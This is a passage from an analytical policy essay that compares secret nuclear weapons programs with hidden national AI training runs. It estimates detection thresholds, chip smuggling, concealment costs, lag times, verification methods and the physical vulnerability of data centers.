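| Hiding | South Africa, Iraq, Libya, Syria | 1 of 10 |
| Hedging | Japan, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Brazil | None while hedging |

The totals match MIT's count of 19 countries that tried to develop nuclear weapons and ten that succeeded. But only one of the ten hiders succeeded, and with a sample that small, the usual statistical method gives a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

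How particular countries are classified matters even more. India appears in MIT's list of sprinters, while Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) discusses it in a chapter on hedgers. Both can be right, because states change strategy. Thompson (2021) notes in *An Analysis of Nuclear Acquisition Theory Hedging Strategies* that Narang's earlier article on the subject identified 47 strategies among 29 states.

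Israel and North Korea are harder to classify. Narang counts both as sheltered, but Israel spent most of the 1960s hiding its reprocessing plant from the government that he says sheltered it. North Korea kept its enrichment plants secret, and in 2017 IndraStra described its "secretive development process" as a success. If Israel counts as a hider, the record improves to two in eleven. If all three sheltered states count as hiders, it improves to four in thirteen, or 31%.

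A state may look sheltered because nobody stopped it. Narang argues that the United States and China could have stopped all three programs and chose not to. This is convincing for Pakistan in the 1980s, when Washington wanted its help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, but doubtful for Israel before 1967, when American officials seem to have believed Israel's deception. Counting successful secret programs as sheltered makes hiding look less effective than it was.

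South Africa's status as the one success is also debatable. Foreign governments had known about its test site since 1977, so it too failed by the stricter standard of finishing undetected.

Not all the failures were due to discovery. Iraq's calutrons were still secret when the country invaded Kuwait and brought on the war that ended the program. A 10% success rate over ten years would mean a yearly risk of about 21% that a program stops for any reason, more than twice the 9% implied by the median time to confirmation. The comparison is rough because the samples differ. Still, bad management, war and political settlements probably ended some programs that secrecy would otherwise have protected.

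By his own count, Narang's theory correctly explains more than 85% of the strategies he identified, but he wrote that a full test was beyond the scope of the article. Switzer considers the theory a useful rule of thumb rather than something statistics can test, partly because a state's trust in its protector matters more than a signed treaty. In a 2022 review, Coe praises *Seeking the Bomb* but says that one could quarrel with its interpretations of some cases. These objections make the exact failure rate unreliable, but most of them don't undermine the finding that hiders usually fail.

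### Would an open program have done better?

Narang's theory predicts that states hide when other governments would otherwise stop them. "If you don't have shelter, then your only option is to hide," he told MIT. Shaw (2022), reviewing *Seeking the Bomb*, writes that these states expect "a violent fate if discovered". Comparing the hiders' record with the sprinters' therefore mostly means comparing states like Libya with states like the Soviet Union, so these figures don't show that the hiders chose badly.

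Whether a state gains by hiding its program depends on how its chances in secret compare with its chances in the open. If hiding succeeds 10% of the time, it is still the better route to a bomb when rivals would stop more than 90% of open attempts. For an open program that needs five years, a 90% chance of being stopped works out to about 37% per year. A country with a hostile and well-armed neighbor could reasonably fear a risk that high.

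Past attacks give such fears some basis. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers more than ten military strikes on nuclear programs, and many of the targets, including Iraq's Osirak reactor, were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards. Safeguards could show what Iraq was doing with the reactor but could not reassure Israel about what Iraq might do later, and Israel knew exactly where the reactor was.

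Openness can therefore add to the danger. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping an agreement, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Where no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the state may prefer secrecy even if it would have kept the agreement. A government that refuses inspectors may be hiding a weapon or protecting itself from attack, and outsiders often can't tell which.

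However, some open programs lasted a long time. Iran ran its enrichment plant at Natanz under inspection for years, and no air force bombed it until June 2025. Iran called the plant civilian, which gave it some protection that an openly declared weapons program would have lacked. For many states that hid their programs, the realistic alternative was to hedge with a declared civilian program that stopped short of a bomb. The argument from selection is a reason to prefer hiding to an open dash for the bomb, but a much weaker reason to prefer it to hedging or giving up.

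The choice also depends on what a government expects to lose if it is caught. Narang thinks such leaders often calculate that "they'll lose the program but not the regime". Assad stayed in power for 17 years after Israel destroyed his reactor. American military action helped remove the rulers of Iraq and Libya, though both countries' nuclear programs had ended years earlier. A ruler who expects to survive exposure may accept a lower chance of success than one with more to lose.

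Selection bias can also make hiding look more successful than it is. Shaw points out that Narang studied only states that had explored nuclear weapons, so his theory cannot explain why most countries never did. Some governments may have considered a secret program and dropped the idea because they expected inspectors or foreign intelligence to find it. The count leaves them out, and if they had tried, the success rate might have been even lower.

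## What would hiding a large AI training run cost?

No hidden national-scale AI training run is publicly known, so there are no accounts to audit as there were for Iraq's nuclear program. Any cost estimate has to start from what such a run needs and how much of that outsiders can see.

A training run is the long computation in which an AI model learns from data. Analysts measure the chips it uses in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their computing power. As with a nuclear plant, a government could try to hide the site, the purpose of a known site, or what it buys for the site.

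### Power, buildings and technicians

Studies of AI verification often use 100,000 H100s as an example of a large cluster. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put its power draw at about 130 megawatts. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, give about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and about 150 with servers and network equipment. Both totals are below the 175-megawatt capacity of the substation at Tarmiya, Iraq's main calutron plant.

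Leading companies now own far more than 100,000 H100s. The American company xAI had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, though not necessarily in one place, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on a proposed AI agreement, says the biggest data centers use entire power plants' worth of electricity. But the same amount of computing needs less power every year, because chips' performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold annually, according to an estimate cited by Scher and Thiergart.

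The chips exchange data constantly during training, so operators pack them close together and connect them through hundreds of network switches. This equipment fails often. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to Teague and colleagues. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many repairs involve unplugging or cleaning a part by hand, so a large cluster needs on-site technicians as well as researchers, and any of these people could reveal the cluster's existence.

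### How large does a data center have to be before outsiders notice it?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) considers several ways a hidden cluster might be discovered. Suppliers of specialized data center equipment might disclose their sales, or a whistleblower might come forward. Inspectors could also visit suspect sites, guided by satellite or aerial images, including infrared ones. The paper also considers false claims about what a known site is used for. For example, a major AI company could look suspicious if it claimed to be spending $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

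For known construction projects, FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images as an independent check on permits and company publications.

The table summarizes findings from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) on how well such methods work as a facility gets smaller. The power figures use the paper's rough rate of one kilowatt per chip, which is lower than the rates used for the totals above.

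| Size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | If nobody tries to hide it | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but outsiders could still miss it |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | Outsiders could miss it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive exterior | No distinctive exterior |

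Analysts recognize a data center in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment, which is unusually large for the size of the building. A smaller facility can use the same kinds of cooling units as an ordinary commercial building. It also leaves fewer records and employs fewer people who might talk.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from one open-source project, Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better and that nobody has studied deliberate concealment in much depth. The column on hidden facilities is therefore mostly their judgment.

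Investigators can use electricity records to decide where to look, but they would need other evidence to tell what a site is for. A data center uses a large, steady amount of power day and night, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 mining sites in the United States, some using up to 500 megawatts. Inspectors at Tarmiya also could not tell what the site was for until a defector explained its purpose.

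### How many chips are unaccounted for?

Counting chips as they leave the factory is probably easier than searching for buildings. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years. If an agreement tracked every new chip after it left the factory, a hidden project would have to rely on chips its owner already had or diverted.

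Koopmanschap and Barten use production figures to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too. That would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

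This limit may be too high, because it assumes one government has collected all the missing chips. It may also be too low, because a chip's owner can be known without its location being known. Public research has located data centers holding only about 15% of the world's chips. An owner could move some of its known chips to a hidden site, and outsiders would find out only if they could count the chips that were left. The limit therefore depends on inspectors being able to check declared stocks, as the IAEA does with uranium.

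### What smuggling to China shows about price and detection

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that smugglers had still moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

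Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first method added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each one sells, which gave 700,000. Averaging the two sets of simulations produced the combined estimate of 660,000.

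Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the reported diversions, and both remain allegations. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other involves about 50,000 chips that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported but that were missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's data centers.

The larger uncertainty is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of all chip smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80% in the main text and 10 to 60% in a note. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may differ greatly from those for chip smuggling. Two earlier estimates, by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are broadly similar, but they add less support than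 they seem to because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both drew on the Center's work.

Epoch AI's count also leaves out computing power that Chinese customers use abroad. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, Chinese companies have been able to buy restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. How many they bought is unclear, but orders to Southeast Asia, where many of these subsidiaries are, rose sharply over the previous year. American guidance lets companies that bought such equipment without a license keep using it until further notice.

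Most of these chips are probably not part of a single hidden project. Dealers told reporters about orders of a few hundred chips, occasionally thousands, from many different buyers. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so the smugglers have to evade American enforcement but not the Chinese government. The estimate is better evidence of how many chips can escape export controls than of how many a government could gather in one place unnoticed.

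Smuggled chips also have a market price, which was missing for most of the nuclear programs. They can sell for 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. In one reported case, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. In another, $180 million worth sold for $230 million. As with Libya's centrifuges, the markup pays for evading export controls as well as for secrecy. A country that made its own chips would avoid the markup.

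### Could a state keep 1% of the world's AI chips?

The most specific estimate for a secret national project comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to place nearly all AI chips in data centers that both can inspect. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox, the group gave a 5 to 20% chance that something like the scenario would happen.

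A supplement to the scenario considers how China might cheat. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that China hides chips as competently as the United States enforces the scenario's policies. On those assumptions, the AI Futures Project estimates with 80% confidence that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation.

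In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one version, the secret project has about 500,000. A single site holding all of them would be five times as large as the one Koopmanschap and Barten consider difficult to hide.

The AI Futures Project's range is plausible if enforcement improves, but may be too low if it doesn't. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have already moved about 3% of the world's computing power to China, more than twice the top of the range. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because evidence of nearly half of that 3% has already surfaced in indictments and news reports, and the United States was not enforcing rules as strict as the scenario's. The unreported part is roughly 1.6% of the world total, close to the top of the range.

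A government could face suspicion, inspections or an attack even if outsiders lack the "unambiguous evidence" that the estimate requires. In the nuclear cases, outsiders typically suspected a program about three years before they could confirm it.

According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the scenario, the plan's designers expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips, partly from manufacturers' customer records, leaving 1.5% hidden. They calculate that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden chips. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a secret project in the scenario would both stay undetected and progress fast enough.

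The essay uses nuclear history as evidence of how long agreements last, citing the American and Russian arms treaties, which held for decades, and the 2015 deal with Iran, which soon broke down. It does not compare a secret AI project with the hidden nuclear plants. The yearly risks from the nuclear cases, about 18% for suspicion and 9% for confirmation, allow a rough comparison. At those rates, a project that needed ten years would have a 14% chance of escaping suspicion and a 39% chance of escaping confirmation. It would also have to make enough technical progress, so an estimate below 10% for its overall chance of success is reasonable if suspicion is enough to stop the project. That estimate may be too low if other governments wait for proof.

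### How many years behind would a hidden project be?

A hidden project's smaller supply of chips can be expressed as a delay in years. Suppose the project has 1/R of the open effort's computing power, and the open effort's computing power grows g-fold each year. The hidden project then has as much computing power as the open effort had L years ago, where g^L = R, so L = ln R / ln g. If the hidden project has 1/200 of the computing power and the open effort's grows fivefold each year, the delay is ln 200 / ln 5, or about 3.3 years.

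The 1/200 figure fits the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which the secret project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world total. About half of the world total goes to AI research, so the project's compute is about 1/200 of the amount used for AI research. The table applies the same assumption to both ends of the group's range and adds a slower growth rate for comparison.

| Hidden share of world computing power | Ratio to open research | Lag at fivefold growth | Lag at threefold growth |
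|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 1/36 | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 0.25% | 1/200 | 3.3 years | 4.8 years |
| 0.1% | 1/500 | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The lag changes little with the number of hidden chips. At fivefold annual growth, having 14 times as many would shorten it by less than two years. The lag also depends on which open effort the hidden project is compared with. The calculation treats all open research as one project. If the leading company had a fifth of the total computing power, the hidden project would have 1/40 as much as that company and would be 2.3 years behind it.

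All these figures assume that both sides use equally good algorithms and that the hidden project's computing power grows as fast as the open effort's. A hidden project that could not get new chips would fall another year behind each year.

An agreement that capped the open effort would let a hidden project catch up over time. If the project kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach the capped level in 3.3 years and then overtake it. That pace would be hard to sustain in secret, especially if the agreement also controlled new chips. If the project could replace its chips with more efficient ones but could not increase its power supply, it would need about 11 years to catch up, assuming efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year. Without any new chips, it would have to rely on better algorithms, and its existing chips would gradually fail.

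The AI Futures Project designed its plan around this problem. In its scenario, the two governments let computing power keep growing in the inspected data centers but strictly limit progress in algorithms, because a secret project can copy a leaked algorithm but not chips. This keeps the open effort ahead while the agreement lasts. But if the agreement collapsed, governments and companies could quickly use a much larger stock of chips for the research it had restricted.

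A cap on computing power would avoid building up that stock, but it would make each hidden chip matter more. Koopmanschap and Barten add that better algorithms and more efficient chips keep shrinking the facility needed for a dangerous model. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit they enforce, eventually to sizes they can no longer detect.

### What would the owner pay and lose?

In two of the diversion cases that Epoch AI lists, H100s are valued at $25,000 each. At that price, 100,000 of them would cost $2.5 billion, and at smugglers' prices they would cost $3.75 billion to $5 billion. If splitting the run among distant sites with slow connections roughly tripled the hardware cost, the smuggled chips would cost $11 billion to $15 billion. Teague and colleagues, who studied data centers on the seabed, concluded that only a well-resourced state willing to accept much higher costs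 and long delays could hide a run of this size there.

Secrecy would also cost the owner revenue. The owner of an open data center can sell computing time or access to the models trained there, but the owner of a hidden one couldn't sell either without having to explain where it came from. No published figure for this loss exists, but the price of the chips gives a rough minimum. If chips last about five years, the open owner of 100,000 H100s has to earn at least $500 million a year from them to recover the purchase price, before paying for electricity, buildings and staff. A commercial buyer presumably expects to earn more.

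Over five years, the lost revenue is at least $2.5 billion, as much as the chips cost at the manufacturer's price. The smugglers' markup adds between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, which brings the concealment premium to roughly $3.75 billion to $5 billion for a cluster of this size at a single site. A dollar figure is more useful here than the cost ratio used for the nuclear programs, because an open data center may pay for itself and leave no net cost to divide by. A government that wanted the model only for military or intelligence work would lose less, since it would not have sold access anyway.

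The loss of outside talent is harder to estimate. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how the United States isolated the scientists who built the first atomic bomb. Their town, Los Alamos, did not appear on maps, families arrived under code names, and children went to school behind fences. The scientists accepted these conditions during a world war, but AI researchers who can publish and change employers freely would probably demand much higher pay to do the same, and some would refuse. A secret project would also struggle to hire foreigners or consult outside experts, as Iraq's calutron program and South Africa's weapons program did.

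Hiring well-known researchers would risk exposing the project. Some proposals for AI agreements include monitoring where researchers work, so a group of specialists who suddenly stopped publishing could attract attention. A government could avoid this by hiring people who were never prominent, but they might take longer to solve the same problems. That delay would add to the 3.3 years, a figure based on a hidden team as capable as the open one.

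## Which nuclear lessons carry over to AI, and which fail?

The estimates for a hidden AI project draw on nuclear history, most directly for the yearly chances that outsiders will suspect or confirm a secret program. A nuclear lesson applies to AI only if the two activities are similar in the ways that lesson depends on, so each lesson needs its own test.

### Does secrecy limit the size of a program?

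Secrecy limited nuclear reactors and calutron plants much more than centrifuge plants, as North Korea's Kangson plant shows. A large AI cluster is more like a reactor because it uses a lot of power and must shed the heat. Secrecy is therefore likely to limit the size of any single AI site.

The size of any one building may not limit a whole hidden AI program. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart expect that developers will be able to split a training run among smaller, distant data centers at a price a determined state would pay. Their example is a run that costs 30% more, though slow connections might triple the cost. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume almost no loss from splitting, to test whether inspection could work even in bad conditions. Even if splitting is that cheap, a hidden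 project is still limited by the number of chips it can obtain. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the fewer than 20 factories that make them instead of relying on finding secret data centers.

### Are suppliers and staff still the weak points?

People who talked exposed more nuclear programs than instruments did. Large-scale AI development typically involves hundreds of people, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and three of the paper's six proposed layers of verification rely on them: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. None needs new technology, so governments could start using them at short notice.

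A state can reduce the risk of leaks by involving only a small group that it vets and watches closely. AI may make this easier by taking over programming and research that people do now. Staff will therefore probably become less of a weak point than they are today, though managers, construction crews and maintenance staff would still know about the site.

AI chip suppliers should be easier to watch than nuclear suppliers were, because a few firms make nearly all advanced chips, whereas the Khan network had parts made or shipped in 13 countries. Baker counts this concentration among the major differences between the two fields. But suppliers can reveal only what they sell, and a government may already own the chips it wants to hide. Tracking works best for new chips, and inspectors would have to trace existing ones retroactively.

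Secrecy may also harm management in both fields. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage an organization's ability to deliberate. This fits the case of the Iraqi scientists who were afraid to tell Saddam Hussein that they would miss their deadline. In another, Ord points to the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project and expects key ideas to leak from even a closely guarded AI project. Both arguments draw on nuclear history, so neither is independent evidence about AI.

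### Hiding the purpose of a known site

Israel kept Dimona's purpose secret much longer than the site itself, and South Africa announced its enrichment plant while lying about what it was for. Lying about a site's purpose should work even better for AI, because forbidden training can use the same chips in the same racks as permitted training, whereas Israel had to conceal a whole underground plant from visitors. Satellite images and intelligence can show the broad shape of a country's investment in computing and power, as Harack and colleagues explain, but they do not reliably show what the computers are calculating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centers are. A government would therefore gain little by hiding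 a large data center and much more by lying about the work inside it.

Inspectors with access to the chips could do better. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes devices to record samples of the data passing between chips, sensors to measure the chips' power use, and trusted computers to rerun random parts of the declared work. Inspectors would then compare the total work the chips had done with what the owner declared, much as the IAEA compares nuclear material with a state's records. Precise checks might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors, since Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone.

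Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of this technology. Until they do, it will be easier to lie about a data center's purpose than it was to lie about Dimona's.

### Why a small secret stage matters more in AI

Argentina, Iran and North Korea all hid their early enrichment work. The AI equivalent, research on a modest number of chips, is just as easy to hide and also yields knowledge that other governments cannot take away.

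However, the small stage becomes more powerful every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. No pilot enrichment plant became that much more productive just because its owner waited. Hidden AI developers who want only an older capability may never need a large stage.

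Owners of large clusters can use better algorithms too, so they should stay ahead as long as they know about those algorithms. Waiting therefore mainly helps a government with a fixed goal, rather than one that wants the best model in the world.

### Six differences that change the price of hiding

| | Nuclear program | AI training | Effect on the price of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A fixed amount of material | Usually a model that can compete with rivals' | Raises it, unless the goal is fixed |
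| Shelf life | Material keeps for decades | Chips lose value within years | Raises it |
| Copying | Every bomb needs more material | Owners can copy a finished model | Lowers it |
| Market | Few legal buyers | A huge legal market | Lowers it |
| Inspection | IAEA safeguards | No comparable system | Lowers it |
| Customers | Usually none | Many, for a commercial developer | Raises it for companies |

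*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon changes a country's position, while the value of AI depends on how well it performs. Secrecy may have delayed South Africa's program by up to five years, but the country still got the deterrent it wanted. If a hidden AI project finished three years behind its rivals, its model could be worth little. According to the article, however, superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage if anyone achieved it; in that case, coming second would be even worse.

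The effect reverses when the goal is fixed, such as building a model that can help with one particular kind of attack. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Together with better algorithms, this would cut the hardware cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 a year. If both trends continued, a model that needs $2.5 billion worth of chips today would need about $42 million worth in three years. This is why PRCP (2024), a research center in Prague, says that a "significant quantity" of computing changes over time, while the IAEA's amounts for plutonium and uranium stay the same.

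**Shelf life.** Syria's uranium metal sat behind a wall for almost 19 years and was still a concern when inspectors found it. Chips become outdated much faster. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, a buyer can match a five-year-old chip for about a quarter of its original price, and the new chip will use less electricity. South Africa could stop making HEU once it had enough for its weapons, but a hidden AI project that wants to keep up has to keep buying chips, and each purchase could expose it.

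A large training run takes months, and afterwards the owner can copy the model elsewhere, so discovery would matter for a shorter time than in a nuclear program. At the 18% yearly risk of suspicion from the nuclear cases, a project that spends two years building a data center and six months training has a 39% chance of arousing suspicion before it finishes, compared with 63% for a five-year nuclear program. The true yearly risk for AI may be quite different, but the shorter exposure would still help the hider.

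Copying also protects a trained model from attack. Israel ended Syria's reactor project by bombing one building, but bombing a data center would not destroy a model that its owner had already copied elsewhere. The owner would still need many chips to run the model at scale. Because models are easy to copy, stealing someone else's is also a cheaper alternative to training one in secret.

Iraq had to invent civilian uses for its nuclear purchases, but a buyer of AI chips hardly needs to, because companies everywhere want the chips. Data centers also provide cover, since more than 80% of their electricity goes to work other than AI, according to an estimate cited by Scher and Thiergart.

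The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) accepts that chips, like fissile material, are a scarce physical input, but argues that AI has no distinction as sharp as the one between civil and military nuclear programs. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that the nuclear line was never so clear, and that most proliferation crises were disputes over where it lay. India's "peaceful" explosion and Iran's declarations about Fordow support this view. But the line is still harder to draw for AI, because many companies have good reason to own or rent 3,000 AI chips, while an ordinary company has no reason to own 3,000 centrifuges.

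The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, but no international agency monitors data centers, and no treaty requires governments to declare them. Iran faced diplomatic consequences for not declaring Fordow, whereas a government that secretly trained a model today would not be breaking any comparable promise.

Two papers argue that inspectors would struggle even if such a system existed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of material, and finds no equivalent for AI capabilities. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. Methods for interpreting the inside of an AI model do not yet produce measurements that can be checked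 this way.

Both papers are right about judging how dangerous a model is. They are less persuasive about finding a hidden training run, because inspectors can count chips much as they count centrifuges. But inspectors would lack anything like particle sampling, for which Baker sees no obvious AI counterpart. Particles exposed past nuclear work at Iran's Kalaye Electric workshop even after a renovation, while inspectors would learn much less about a data center's past once it had been emptied.

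**Customers.** AI companies need to make their models widely available to earn money, according to AI Frontiers. A hidden cluster brings in no such income. The nuclear programs gave up almost no income by hiding, since Natanz and Valindaba were never going to make much money. The lost income matters much less to a government, or to a company that hides one training run in a data center that otherwise serves paying customers.

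### What do studies of verification conclude?

In a 2023 study, Baker concluded with cautious optimism that, if states prepared in time, the foreseeable difficulties of checking an agreement on large-scale AI training would mostly be ones that nuclear arms control had already overcome. Baker did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI, but the argument rests on nuclear history that anyone can check.

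Baker compares the likely objections to AI inspections with objections that states once raised to nuclear ones. The most serious is that inspectors might learn secrets. Yet nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear plants were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Under a later treaty, New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. Baker's rough calculations suggest that the expense and disruption of inspecting large data centers would be similar to or lower than what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. Building verification features into chips would cost extra.

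Baker's hope depends on engineers developing ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data, and on governments setting up at least a limited inspection system that they can expand quickly. The history of nuclear safeguards shows why the second matters. The IAEA began with research reactors and took on more only gradually. Its negotiators left secret plants largely out of the original system, partly because they expected intelligence agencies to find and report them. The agencies missed Iraq's calutrons, and closing the gap took a new protocol that some governments still have not accepted.

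Later studies are more detailed and reach similarly hopeful conclusions. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think verification would probably be feasible even at short notice if countries let inspectors into their data centers, because physical access can replace much of the missing technology. They also warn that highly capable AI might defeat verification methods designed before it existed.

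These studies mostly concern chips that inspectors know about. A state that hides a cluster will not let anyone attach a sensor to it, so the most advanced methods would not apply. The studies rely on chip tracking and intelligence agencies to find hidden sites, much as the IAEA relies on tips. Their optimism is therefore better justified for detecting when known chips are used for something other than their declared purpose than for finding secret sites.

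An inspection agency also needs governments to act on what it finds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Baker's conclusion but stresses that the IAEA works by consent and cannot enforce the rules itself. North Korea exploited this weakness when it expelled the inspectors, and an AI agency would probably have the same weakness.

### How damaging are the objections to the analogy?

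Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, rejected the comparison early, arguing that the technologies are very different. The AI Frontiers article develops this into the strongest case against the comparison. It argues that nuclear controls work because a group of exporters can withhold materials that nobody else can supply, and that AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China, Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number anyone needs.

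The smuggling is weaker evidence than the article suggests, because most chips still have known owners. Nuclear export controls also failed to stop some purchases, such as Libya's. The argument about algorithms is harder to rebut, because it implies any limit on chips will become less effective over time.

The article's objections also have opposite implications for how much secrecy would set back an AI project. If governments cannot control chips, hiding does little to hold a project back. But if the value of AI depends on staying close to the leader, hiding sacrifices much of that value, because a secret project falls behind. The article does not need to reconcile the two objections because it is about whether an agency like the IAEA could stop AI from spreading, which is harder than detecting one large training run.

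Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful whether or not the technologies are alike, because the nuclear record supplies concepts and warnings, and because it helps to know when a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This justifies comparing mechanisms, such as how suppliers exposed a program, but not applying nuclear numbers to AI. The yearly risks of 9% and 18% come from about ten nuclear sites, and Hatz's argument gives no reason to rely on them for data centers.

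### Will the Gulf strikes drive data centers underground?

Until 2026, AI companies worried more about intruders than about air attacks. At the end of February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the next day Iran sent drones against American-owned data centers in the Gulf. Drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The attacks damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Nearly 60 Amazon services went down, and these were believed to be the first military attacks on big American technology companies, according to TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*.

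More than six months later, Amazon's facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* report, says Amazon had restored only five services at each, while more than 130 were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain. The facilities were ordinary cloud data centers. AI data centers are usually much larger, which makes them easier targets, and they cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity. Emirati officials have suggested building data centers underground and placing drone defenses nearby.

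Burying a data center may add only modestly to the cost of an AI project. Larry Hall, whose company sells space in bunkers, says in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones 2026) that a hardened bunker in the United States costs over $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as building above ground. An average-sized data center might need a $200 million shelter, about $100 million more than an ordinary building. That extra $100 million would add 2% to the cost of a project with 100 megawatts of AI equipment, which would total about $5 billion, and 10% to the cost of one with only 20 megawatts. Hall has a commercial interest in bunkers, and his figures leave out power and cooling, which are harder to provide underground.

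Delay could be the greater expense. Hall expects an underground facility to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. Iran could wait for Fordow because enriched uranium does not go out of date, but a company that opens its data center a year late loses a year of revenue and falls behind its competitors.

Burial would also protect an AI data center less well than it protected Fordow, because a data center needs far more electricity than a centrifuge plant and has to remove nearly all of that energy as heat. An attacker who could not reach the chips could still destroy the power lines or cooling equipment.

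Dispersal is the more likely response. Amazon already divides each of its regions into at least three groups of data centers, all within 100 km of each other, so that others can take over when one fails. This works well for banking apps and websites, but for AI training it works only as well as developers can split a run among distant sites. If they learn to do that cheaply, they will have reasons other than secrecy to disperse.

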